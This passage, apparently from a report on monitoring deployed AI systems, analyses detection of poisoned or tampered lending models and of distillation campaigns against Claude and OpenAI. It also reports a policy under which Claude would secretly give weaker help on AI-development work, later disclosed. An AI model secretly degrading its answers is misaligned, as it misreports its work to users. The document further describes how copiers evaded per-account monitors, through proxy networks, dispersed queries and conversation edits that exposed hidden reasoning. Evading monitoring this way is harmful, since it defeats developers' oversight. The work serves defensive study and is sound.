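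Loan repayments can provide evidence of an attack. If someone has secretly raised a lending model's standard for one group, the members who still get loans should repay unusually well. By the time the lender sees this, the model may have been refusing good applicants for a year or more.

### Attack, drift or a new policy

Suppose the ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.78 and stays there. The lender can first rescore a fixed reference set, such as 2,000 old applications, on the live system and compare the results with the original scores. Credit-scoring models normally give the same application the same score every time, so this comparison involves no sampling error. If even one score differs, the model or the code around it has changed.

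The lender should then compare the version in use with the last approved version, which it can do by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of files. Hall recommends version control for scoring code, as for any other critical software.

| Scores on the reference set | Version | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The same | As approved | Different applicants, false applications or a new approval threshold |
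| Different | A new version that somebody approved | A side effect of retraining, or poisoned training data |
| Different | No approved change | A planted rule, a substituted model or a technical fault |

A change of policy can look alarming because it can push the ratio of two groups' approval rates below four-fifths even when nobody has touched the model. For example, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a lender that becomes more cautious and cuts the reference group's approval rate from 60 to 40 per cent will lower the ratio from 0.85 to 0.79. The lender therefore has to record its thresholds along with its model versions.

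A change in who applies can also shift the ratio between two groups' approval rates. Suppose the lender approves 70 per cent of people who apply at a branch and 40 per cent of those who apply online, whatever their group. Two thirds of the reference group use branches, so its approval rate is 60 per cent. If an advertising campaign reduces the share of the other group who use branches from 37 to 23 per cent, that group's approval rate falls from 51 to 47 per cent and the ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.78. Splitting the results by channel shows that the ratio within each is still exactly 1, so the fall comes from the change in where people apply.

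The same split can expose an attack on the monitor itself. Someone could make the lender look biased by sending 60 hopeless applications in the names of people from the second group. The lender would then approve 255 of 560 instead of 255 of 500, and the ratio would drop to 0.76 without any change to the model. The model would still score the reference set as before, and the extra refusals would probably come from a few accounts.

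Poisoned training data are the hardest to identify, because the retrained model is an approved version. The lender can retrain it several times, leaving out one source of data each time, and see whether the ratio on the reference set recovers. If it recovers only when one broker's records are left out, those records are worth checking, although the broker's clients may just differ from everyone else's. Hall also mentions removing training rows that reduce accuracy, which should work better against Chan and Tong's attack than against anchoring, because anchoring reduces accuracy less.

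A reference set, like a test before release, misses a planted rule if none of the old applications meets the rule's conditions. An insider could even write a rule that ignores applications from before a certain date. The lender can make this harder by giving the old applications new dates, mixing them with live ones, and keeping them away from the people who edit the code.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

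Many banks already run these tests, as Hall noted in 2019, but for legal reasons and not to detect attacks. Under the long-standing US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. During 2025 and 2026, the federal government withdrew much of its support for this doctrine. According to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), an executive order directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

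The greatest change for lenders is a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that ends disparate-impact liability under the bureau's Equal Credit Opportunity Act regulations. The rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the regulator of national banks has also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

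Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. The parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well find that the act never allowed disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed on 29 October.

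The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed to withdraw its own disparate-impact regulations. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that the protection would remain but could become harder to enforce, because its interpretation would be left entirely to the courts.

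The four-fifths rule has lost federal support in employment too. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the 1978 guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. National Law Review reports that the employment commission projected in its agenda that it would rescind its interpretive rules in the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The office's opinion does not bind the courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the act's employment provisions in 1991.

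State law may still require what federal regulators no longer require. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil-rights protections, including those in lending. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids.

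## What operating and account data reveal that single queries do not

Someone who copies a lender's model does not change its approval rates for any group, and may send only applications that look honest. The lender can still examine usage data that do not depend on what any single application contains, such as how many applications arrive, how long the model takes to score them, who sends them and who pays for the service.

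### Statistics about the whole service

The 2019 O'Reilly essay proposes detecting unusual operating data with an autoencoder, like the one that checks applications for unusual combinations. It would learn to reconstruct normal readings of requests, delays, simultaneous users, and processor, memory and disk load, and would raise an alarm when the reconstructed readings differed too much from the real ones.

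Unlike a separate limit on each statistic, an autoencoder also learns how the statistics move together. On a busy morning, requests, users and processor load all rise. If requests double while the number of users stays the same, somebody is probably using a program to send them. If processor load doubles while requests stay the same, somebody may be sending inputs that take the model unusually long to process, or an engineer may have installed a faulty update, and the lender's staff would have to find out which.

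Operating statistics might also expose the theft of a model's weights, which leaves no trace in the queries. Copying a file of several hundred gigabytes causes disk and network activity that customers' requests would not explain. But a lender's scoring model may be a smaller file than a photograph, so its theft would probably go unnoticed. A hidden rule in the scoring code or a single false application would not noticeably change these statistics either.

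Whether operating and account data expose extraction depends on how fast the copier sends queries. Tramèr and colleagues sent the 1,150 queries for their German credit tree in under 11 minutes. A lender with 10,000 applications a month receives two or three in that time, so even a crude alarm would go off. If the copier spread the queries over a month, they would add about 38 applications a day to the usual 333. The daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 18, so the lender might well attribute this rise of about two standard deviations to its advertising.

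The same 38 applications would stand out in the records of a broker who normally sends five a day. But if the copier spread them across 20 brokers' accounts, each account would send only about two more than usual.

Checking the whole system often produces many false alarms. One reading a minute makes 43,200 readings in a 30-day month, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 43 false alarms.

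### Attackers in the laboratory and in practice

Many experiments on extraction assume a single client who chooses each query carefully because queries cost money. PRADA, for instance, analyses each client's queries separately. Real attackers seem to rely less on mathematics and more on organisation. Apruzzese and colleagues titled the study mentioned earlier *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) because the phishers in it cropped and blurred pictures rather than computing gradients, which give the effect of each small change on the model's score.

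Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes similar trial and error by a company that was copying Claude. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. Most of the methods failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The report also describes proxy services, which pass their customers' requests to Claude through accounts of their own. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from honest customers.

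In another case from the report, staff could not have recognised the operation from any single exchange. A studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these characters talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no conversation showed that the studio advertised its characters as human and charged people to talk to them. Most of its accounts belonged to proxy networks, which Anthropic often disrupts through its general checks for account abuse.

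Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and they cover only attackers it caught. Someone who slowly copied a model through one account under their real name would be much less likely to appear in such a report. The cases are good evidence that a detector that examines each client separately misses an important kind of attacker, but not that every attacker works this way.

### The links that exposed the first campaigns

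Google has complained of a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed much larger campaigns against Claude to three Chinese companies, counting over 16 million prompt-and-answer exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

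| Company | Exchanges | Signals that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

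Metadata are data about a request, such as its time and origin, rather than its content. Anthropic compared IP addresses, which identify internet connections. In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors.

The average account sent only about 670 exchanges, less than half the 1,500-query window that Liu and colleagues' detector needs. An owner who examined accounts one at a time would therefore have had little data on many of them. Some accounts were much busier, since Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through hundreds of accounts, which must have sent several thousand each on average. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek's operators coordinated their accounts partly to avoid detection. Dividing the work made each account look less busy, but Anthropic could connect the accounts through their coordination.

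Repeated content also helped to connect accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send this prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow ability. An honest software company may also send the same instructions that often, because its product adds them to every customer's question, but it has less reason to divide them among hundreds of accounts.

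One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. This mixing greatly weakens the signal in Liu and colleagues' test, because the signal depends on the square of the copiers' share. Closing accounts did not stop the campaigns for long, because new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, according to Just Security.

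### Copying with other people's questions

ASIS International reports that the White House accused China in an April memo of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July, about nine times the February total for all three companies. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

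Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. It hid the connections of the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies (services that route traffic through household internet connections). When Anthropic banned this pool, the traffic quickly moved to the other. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting so it can remove the whole group instead of one account at a time. The drawback is that the copier keeps collecting answers during the investigation.

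Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise from its queries. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests and used a network of 5,380 accounts. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement at DeepSeek and says that Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations and later replayed them through Claude.

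Honest users wrote these requests to do real work, so Moonshot did not have to construct honest-looking queries, as the copier in Karchmer's theorem does. A detector that examined only the content of the requests would have had almost nothing to find. The model's owner could still notice that thousands of supposedly separate customers belonged to one network.

An owner who knows that accounts belong to one network may still not know who is using it. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all the requests in such a pool to one company would exaggerate that company's copying and miss the others'. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders cannot check the account records behind them. On 9 September China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar American accusations as lacking factual and legal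 grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

### The indicators in the joint advisory

The ministry was responding to the advisory that NSA, CISA and FBI published that month. Besides unusual prompts and networks, the agencies advise American AI companies to watch for three patterns of use:

- An unusual ratio of subscriptions to usage. A subscription costs the same however much of its allowance the customer uses, and most people leave some of it unused. The agencies found that copiers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, so one would expect these subscriptions to run close to their limits.
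- New accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. A new customer usually tries a few questions first, whereas a copier who has just lost an account already has a program and a list of prompts waiting.
- Throughput on the scale of a large business. An account that a supposed individual opened should not process as many requests as a company with a thousand employees.

All three indicators can flag honest customers. Suppose that 200,000 honest people open accounts in a week and 1 per cent of them, or 2,000, go straight to the maximum because they have an urgent project. If copiers open another 2,000 accounts and use all of them fully, half of the accounts that this indicator flags will be honest. The indicator is more useful when combined with the links described above. A hundred new accounts that share a payment method and all reach their limits on the first day are much more suspicious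 than a hundred unconnected accounts that do so, although a software company that has just bought subscriptions for its programmers might look the same.

### A campaign with two prompts a day from each user

Checking individual accounts for heavy use would not have exposed the campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September. In *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it found 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

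Sixteen thousand prompts from 4,000 users over two days averages two prompts per user per day. The table compares this rate with those of the campaigns against Claude for which Anthropic gave enough figures. The averages assume that each network divided its requests evenly.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts or users | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its height | Nearly 3,000,000 | 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
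| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The advisory's indicators might well have caught accounts that sent 860 requests a day, but they would have missed users who sent two, or even 13, because ordinary customers send more than that.

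OpenAI connected the 4,000 users through their prompts. Getting a model to reveal protected reasoning takes unusual requests, and once investigators recognise the method, they can search everyone's traffic for it. Single queries can therefore expose someone copying a model when the copying requires requests that honest customers never make. Before investigators know the method, a few odd prompts from one user may look like curiosity, but similar prompts from many users suggest a campaign.

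Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for its claim that people working for Moonshot were behind a core group of the users. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. After closing the accounts, it tightened its controls on new registrations, expanded its monitoring of networks and fixed the fault that made the method possible.

### Mistakes in linking accounts

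To find a campaign spread across accounts that each send few queries, an owner has to group the accounts before examining their combined traffic. The software can link any two accounts that share a payment card, a device or an IP address, and treat all accounts connected by a chain of links as one group. None of the 4,000 users in OpenAI's case sent enough prompts to fill a 1,500-query window, but together they sent enough to fill ten.

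Honest people may also share these details, as when a family uses one card or a university sends thousands of students' requests through one IP address. Chains of linked accounts can make such coincidences much worse, because an account joins a group if it shares a detail with any member. In a large random network where each account has an accidental link to 0.5 others on average, the groups stay small. At an average of 1.5 links, about 58 per cent of accounts join a single group, although most of their owners are unrelated. The model's owner can avoid this by ignoring addresses that many people use, or by requiring two shared details for every link.

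OpenAI's bans in November suggest that honest users have reason to worry about this. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), reporting on what OpenAI published on 20 November, says that the company closes whole networks at once, between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week. Twelve days earlier, 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) had collected complaints on social media about sudden bans. Many came from people who had resold access or shared subscriptions, but some users said that nobody else had used their accounts. The complaints cannot provide a false-positive rate, because OpenAI had not commented on those bans at the time and people who have broken the rules may deny it.

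Around 2 November, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, according to 机器之心. This makes large networks of accounts more expensive to run. But it also forces people copying its models to spread their accounts across many cards and devices, which leaves investigators with fewer shared details to link those accounts.

### What Anthropic's October figures measure

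On 12 October Anthropic announced that new methods had reduced the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. Citing what it called early evidence, the company said the number was now "10 to 100 times lower", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure leaves out ordinary answers, which distillers can also use for training.

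Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the fall it measures may overstate the true fall. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning, 95 of them in ways Anthropic could see. If the new defences cut those 95 units to one and left the other five alone, Anthropic would measure a fall of 99 per cent, but the true fall would be 94 per cent. If the distillers also found another way to take 20 units that Anthropic could not see, the true fall would be 74 per cent and Anthropic would still measure 99. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the companies Anthropic describes have repeatedly changed their methods when it blocked them.

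The figure also does not measure how much of the improvement came from monitoring. Some of Anthropic's measures detect copiers, while others make copying less rewarding even when it goes unnoticed. Anthropic's September report, for example, describes a change that stops new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A fall of 90 per cent could come mostly from changes like this one.

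Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for the classifiers, the programs that detect extraction attempts. If this is a share of requests, a service with 10 million honest requests a day might wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. If the errors are also independent, a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would have up to an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag each day. The errors may well not be independent, since the same unusual but honest work could trigger the classifier repeatedly. If the rate is instead a share of accounts, it would affect far fewer people.

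The fall in extracted tokens measures how much less was taken after the changes, not what share of attempts the system caught. To estimate that detection rate, Anthropic could have its own staff run disguised copying campaigns and count how many the system found.

The number of banned accounts is an even weaker measure. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation. Suppose a proxy network opens 1,000 accounts a day and each survives for five days. The network then has 5,000 working accounts at any time, and the model's owner bans 7,000 a week. If better detection cuts the survival time to 12 hours, the network has only 500 working accounts, but the owner still bans 7,000 a week. Account survival time would be a much more informative figure to publish.

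### What several companies can see together

A copier can also divide the work among companies. NSA, CISA and FBI found that Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests over several model developers, cloud providers and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one account. Their software switches to another route when the current one is blocked. If a copier's queries made up 10 per cent of one company's traffic, dividing them among five companies of the same size would reduce the share to 2 per cent at each and make the signal in Liu and colleagues' test 25 times weaker.

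Aggregators also automatically hide their users' metadata from the model's developer. The developer sees one large customer where there may be 10,000 small ones, so only the aggregator could use payments or addresses to separate the users copying the model from the rest.

One company may see only part of an operation. In a campaign to copy computer security skills, Zhipu collected solutions to security problems from another American laboratory's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them, according to Anthropic. Anthropic could see the grading, which many honest developers also do, while the other laboratory could see the requests for solutions. By comparing records, the two companies could have matched the answers the other model wrote with those Claude graded.

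Sharing data also lets one company use what another has learned. The method that OpenAI blocked in July closely resembles one that Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used against Claude. The campaign against OpenAI lasted about four weeks, and an early warning from another company might have shortened it. Johnson reports that OpenAI has since shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum and believes other companies' models have the same weakness.

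Suppose that a proxy network pays with the same 1,000 cards at three companies, and that each company alone would identify 400 of them. If the companies' mistakes are unrelated, a shared list would contain about 784 of the cards. But if each company also wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers' cards, the list would include about 3 per cent of those cards. The companies could instead act only on cards that at least two of them had flagged. They would then catch about 352 of the network's cards, fewer than each catches alone, but would affect only about 0.03 per cent of honest customers' cards. Sharing can therefore give the companies more detections or fewer false alarms, and they have to choose a balance between the two.

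The advisory recommends correlating activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Anthropic has said since February that it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Competition law may limit such cooperation. *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, on the unofficial news site The Slop News, cites unnamed people who say the companies are unsure what antitrust guidance lets them share. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a centre where companies could exchange this kind of information.

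Even complete sharing among developers would not expose every copier. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. SenseTime did not need an account to get those records, so no developer could have found one to close. Anthropic could at most have noticed the intermediaries, whose traffic came from people using Claude for their own purposes.

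## What to do with an alarm, and what monitoring costs

Most of the accounts that a detector flags may belong to honest people. Suppose that a service checks 10,000 accounts every day, five of which belong to people copying its model, and that the detector flags all five. If it also flags 0.3 per cent of honest accounts, the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for windows of honest queries, it will flag about 30 honest accounts. An owner who closed every flagged account would then shut out about six honest customers for each copier.

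False alarms also add up over time. If the detector's errors are random from day to day, an honest account has an 8.6 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month, so about 860 accounts would have one. If the detector reacts to something lasting, such as a customer's unusual line of business, it will flag the same 30 accounts every day. Those errors are easier to fix, because staff can check the accounts once and mark them as honest.

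### Adding a second signal

The owner could also check which accounts share a payment card with other suspicious accounts. Suppose this check flags 80 per cent of copiers and 2 per cent of honest customers. On average, both checks then flag four of the five copiers and 0.6 of the 30 honest accounts. About 87 per cent of the accounts flagged by both checks belong to copiers, but the second check misses one copier.

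The general rule uses odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × detection rate / false-positive rate

Before any check, the odds that an account belongs to a copier are 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000. The detector multiplies them by 1 / 0.003, or 333, which brings them to 1 to 6. The payment check multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.02, or 40, and the odds become 6.7 to 1 in favour of a copier.

The multiplication is valid only if the two checks' errors are independent. A software company whose programmers share a card and ask similar technical questions could set off both checks for the same innocent reason. If 10 of the 30 honest accounts shared a card, only four of the 14 double alarms would be correct.

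An owner can run a check that uses little compute on all traffic, and a better one on whatever the first check flags. Anthropic's two-stage output classifier works this way. The company's paper *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage can raise more false alarms without frustrating users, because its flags alone don't cause refusals.

How severe a response can be also depends on the odds. When six of every seven flagged accounts are honest, a response is worthwhile only if the good it does against a copier is more than six times the harm it does to an honest customer. After a double alarm, a response can be worthwhile even if the harm to an honest customer is more than six times the good against a copier.

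### Responses from mild to severe

The table orders the main responses roughly by severity. It uses the five parts of control set out earlier.

| Response | Control it protects or restores | Harm to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Record the query | None directly, but it preserves evidence | Less privacy |
| Ask for identification | Safeguards that depend on knowing the customer | Delay and paperwork |
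| Slow the account down | What remains of exclusive possession and secrecy | Longer waits |
| Send the case to a person | Predictable behaviour, for that case | Delay, and a stranger reads the query |
| Use the benchmark model | Predictable behaviour, for that case | Possibly a worse decision |
| Alter the answer | What remains of exclusive possession and secrecy | A worse answer, perhaps without notice |
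| Refuse the request | Secrecy and safeguards, for that request | No answer |
| Close the account | What remains of exclusive possession and secrecy | Loss of the service |
| Withdraw the model | Predictable behaviour, once a clean version replaces it | Everybody loses the service for a time |

If legitimate users can identify themselves, a false alarm may inconvenience them only once. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a verification programme for security professionals whose legitimate work Claude's safeguards block. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and attest to their own security controls. A licensed broker could give a lender the same information in an afternoon, whereas a proxy network would need thousands of convincing identities.

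Slowing an account down gives staff time to investigate. At a limit of 50 queries a day, the 1,150 queries that copied the German credit tree in minutes would take 23 days. An honest but busy broker would also hit that limit but could ask the lender to raise it.

A lender can send a doubtful application to an employee or use its benchmark model's decision. The owner of a large language model cannot have employees answer millions of questions, so the nearest equivalent is to pass a flagged request to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how customers can set this up for Claude. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the customer can see the switch. Later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so a false alarm can affect more than the request that triggered it.

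Closing an account does little good if the attacker has another one ready. Anthropic has tried to make replacement accounts less useful. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns an encrypted record of that reasoning, called a thinking block, which the customer's program sends back with the next message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, on several recent models only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it. An attacker copying the model therefore can't use blocks collected on a closed account in a new, unlinked one.

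Withdrawing the model makes sense mainly after a lender discovers a backdoor or poisoned data. If it has kept earlier versions, it can return to one and use the benchmark in the meantime. It should first have much stronger evidence than one unusual score, for example a scoring file that differs from the approved version.

None of these responses recovers a copy, because they all act on the owner's service and the copy runs on somebody else's computer. If the lender stops the extraction after 600 of the 1,150 queries, the copier has only part of the tree. A day later the copier has all of it, and the lender would need a court order or the copier's agreement to have it deleted.

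### Changing the service for everybody

An owner who recognises a method of attack can sometimes block it instead of looking for the people who use it. People trying to copy Claude used to edit the conversation before a thinking block, which could make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it. The API now returns an error if a thinking block comes back with different instructions, tools or messages from those that produced it. The rule first applied to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the highest concentration of abuse. It covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

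This protects secrecy, and the owner doesn't have to judge whether any particular customer is a copier. But some honest developers' programs shorten the early part of a long conversation to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools, and these edits can now cause errors. Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks, but Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic offers other ways to make the common edits, but developers have to build them into their programs.

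### Secretly altered answers

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes: shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The developer would not tell the account holder, because a copier who knew of the change could find a way around it, but the agencies want developers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

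The advisory's summary uses the word "suspected" for the attempts, but Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the recommendation concerns "high-confidence" cases. The difference matters because, in the example above, an owner who altered answers after one signal would give worse service to 30 honest customers and five copiers, while waiting for both signals would affect four copiers and, on most days, at most one honest customer.

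Three months before the advisory, Anthropic had announced hidden limits of its own. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card describing the model's abilities and safety. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quotes a passage on requests to help develop advanced language models, for example by designing chips or training software. Anthropic would make Claude less effective at such work by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity or weights, and users would not be able to see the change. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

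Willison, a programmer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that purpose and let everyone else use it.

Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the limits the day after the release, but it kept them in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

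The two policies had different targets. Anthropic's hidden limits applied to a kind of work, so even a correctly classified researcher would have received worse help without knowing it. (According to the system card, Anthropic's measures against distillation were visible.) Under the advisory, an honest customer would receive altered answers only by mistake. Under either policy, though, a misjudged user would have no way to find out and appeal.

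The best argument for secrecy is that attackers learn from visible refusals. The company that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, described earlier, was trying to learn which methods worked, and every refusal ruled one out. But the owner also learns from visible refusals, because honest customers complain about them. An owner who secretly alters answers doesn't get those complaints and may never learn that its false-positive rate is too high. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advisory is public, honest heavy users may wonder whether they too are getting worse answers.

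The alterations may also fail to hinder copiers. Snorkel AI, which sells training data, summarises an experiment in which researchers trained a student model on reasoning traces into which they had put errors. The errors had little effect on how well the student learned to reason, apparently because it learned the structure of the reasoning more than the content of each step. Shortening the reasoning seems to hinder copiers more, judging by Anthropic's test of students trained on summaries. A developer can openly show summaries to everyone and get part of the benefit without using a detector or misleading anybody.

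### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic charges customers for some refused requests, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If Claude's classifiers refuse a request before an answer begins, the customer pays when the reason is biological harm, the development of competing AI models, or an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning. The customer pays nothing for requests refused as possible cyberattacks or under the remaining usage rules. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the request and the text already sent, whatever the reason.

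The charge is unlikely to stop somebody who is still looking for a method. At one cent per blocked request, 12,000 failed tests would cost $120. The charge could matter more to an operation as large as Alibaba's, which sent nearly 3 million requests on its busiest day. If Anthropic blocked all of them, that day's bill would be nearly $30,000, although somebody else would pay it if the network used stolen cards.

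As of September 2026, Anthropic says it charges in these categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" there. The volume could be low even if most refusals in a category were mistakes. If a category produced 1,000 refusals a day and 600 were mistakes, honest customers would pay most of the charges. Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category for competing models. A program that prompts Claude to fill in a field labelled "reasoning" can trigger the category for extraction. When a request is refused in a charged category and falls back to another model, the customer pays for both attempts.

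Such charges also earn an owner a little money from its own mistakes. If the owner published the share of refusals in each category that turn out to be wrong, customers could judge whether the charges are fair. Refunding customers who successfully appeal would remove the financial incentive.

### Staff time and other burdens

If staff take 20 minutes to check each of the 35 daily alarms in the example, they will spend nearly 12 hours a day on them, which at $50 an hour costs about $213,000 a year. With the second signal, they would check fewer than five alarms a day, for about $28,000 a year. That equals the expected annual loss in the earlier example of 20 dishonest applicants, so a lender that stood to lose no more than that would at best break even. A service with 10 million accounts and the same error rates would have 35,000 alarms a day from the first detector alone, enough work for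 nearly 1,500 people.

The most systematic account of what hinders monitoring comes from Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March as AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal staff, 26 outside specialists and 157 members of a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted what people had said and written into six categories of monitoring:

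- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operations: whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- Human factors: whether the system is clear to the people who use it and gives them good results.
- Security: whether it is vulnerable to attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
- Large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects help people to flourish.

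Many of the obstacles apply to all six. Participants complained that they lacked trusted standards, monitoring was expensive, qualified staff were hard to find, and competition rewarded companies for moving fast. Others said that new versions of AI products arrive faster than people can adapt their checks. One participant did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly, so some organisations may be paying for monitoring without being ready to act on its alarms.

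Rao and colleagues also describe records scattered across distributed infrastructure. This would be a particular problem for a lender that keeps applications, payments and model versions in separate systems, because it could not easily compare the signals that are most useful together. But data that a company already collects to keep its service running can also serve as operational signals of an attack, at little extra cost.

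The report is good evidence of which problems practitioners notice, but it does not measure how common or costly they are. It also contains little about the attacks discussed here. The only obstacle it lists specifically under security is the difficulty of detecting deception by the AI system itself. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their detailed accounts of copying campaigns.

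### Logs as private data and as a target

An owner must store old queries to compare new ones with them. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how they could review logs while preserving users' privacy, and Rao and colleagues list possible privacy violations among the barriers to monitoring. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of a person's activity can help an outsider identify them, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. They also cite a warning that companies may not legally be able to share logs containing personal data without consent, which limits the cooperation between developers that the joint advisory recommends.

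Some responses to false alarms require customers to give up more privacy. For example, Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals requires customers to allow data retention. A security firm that has promised its clients that no outsider will store their data might have to choose between that promise and access to Claude's full abilities.

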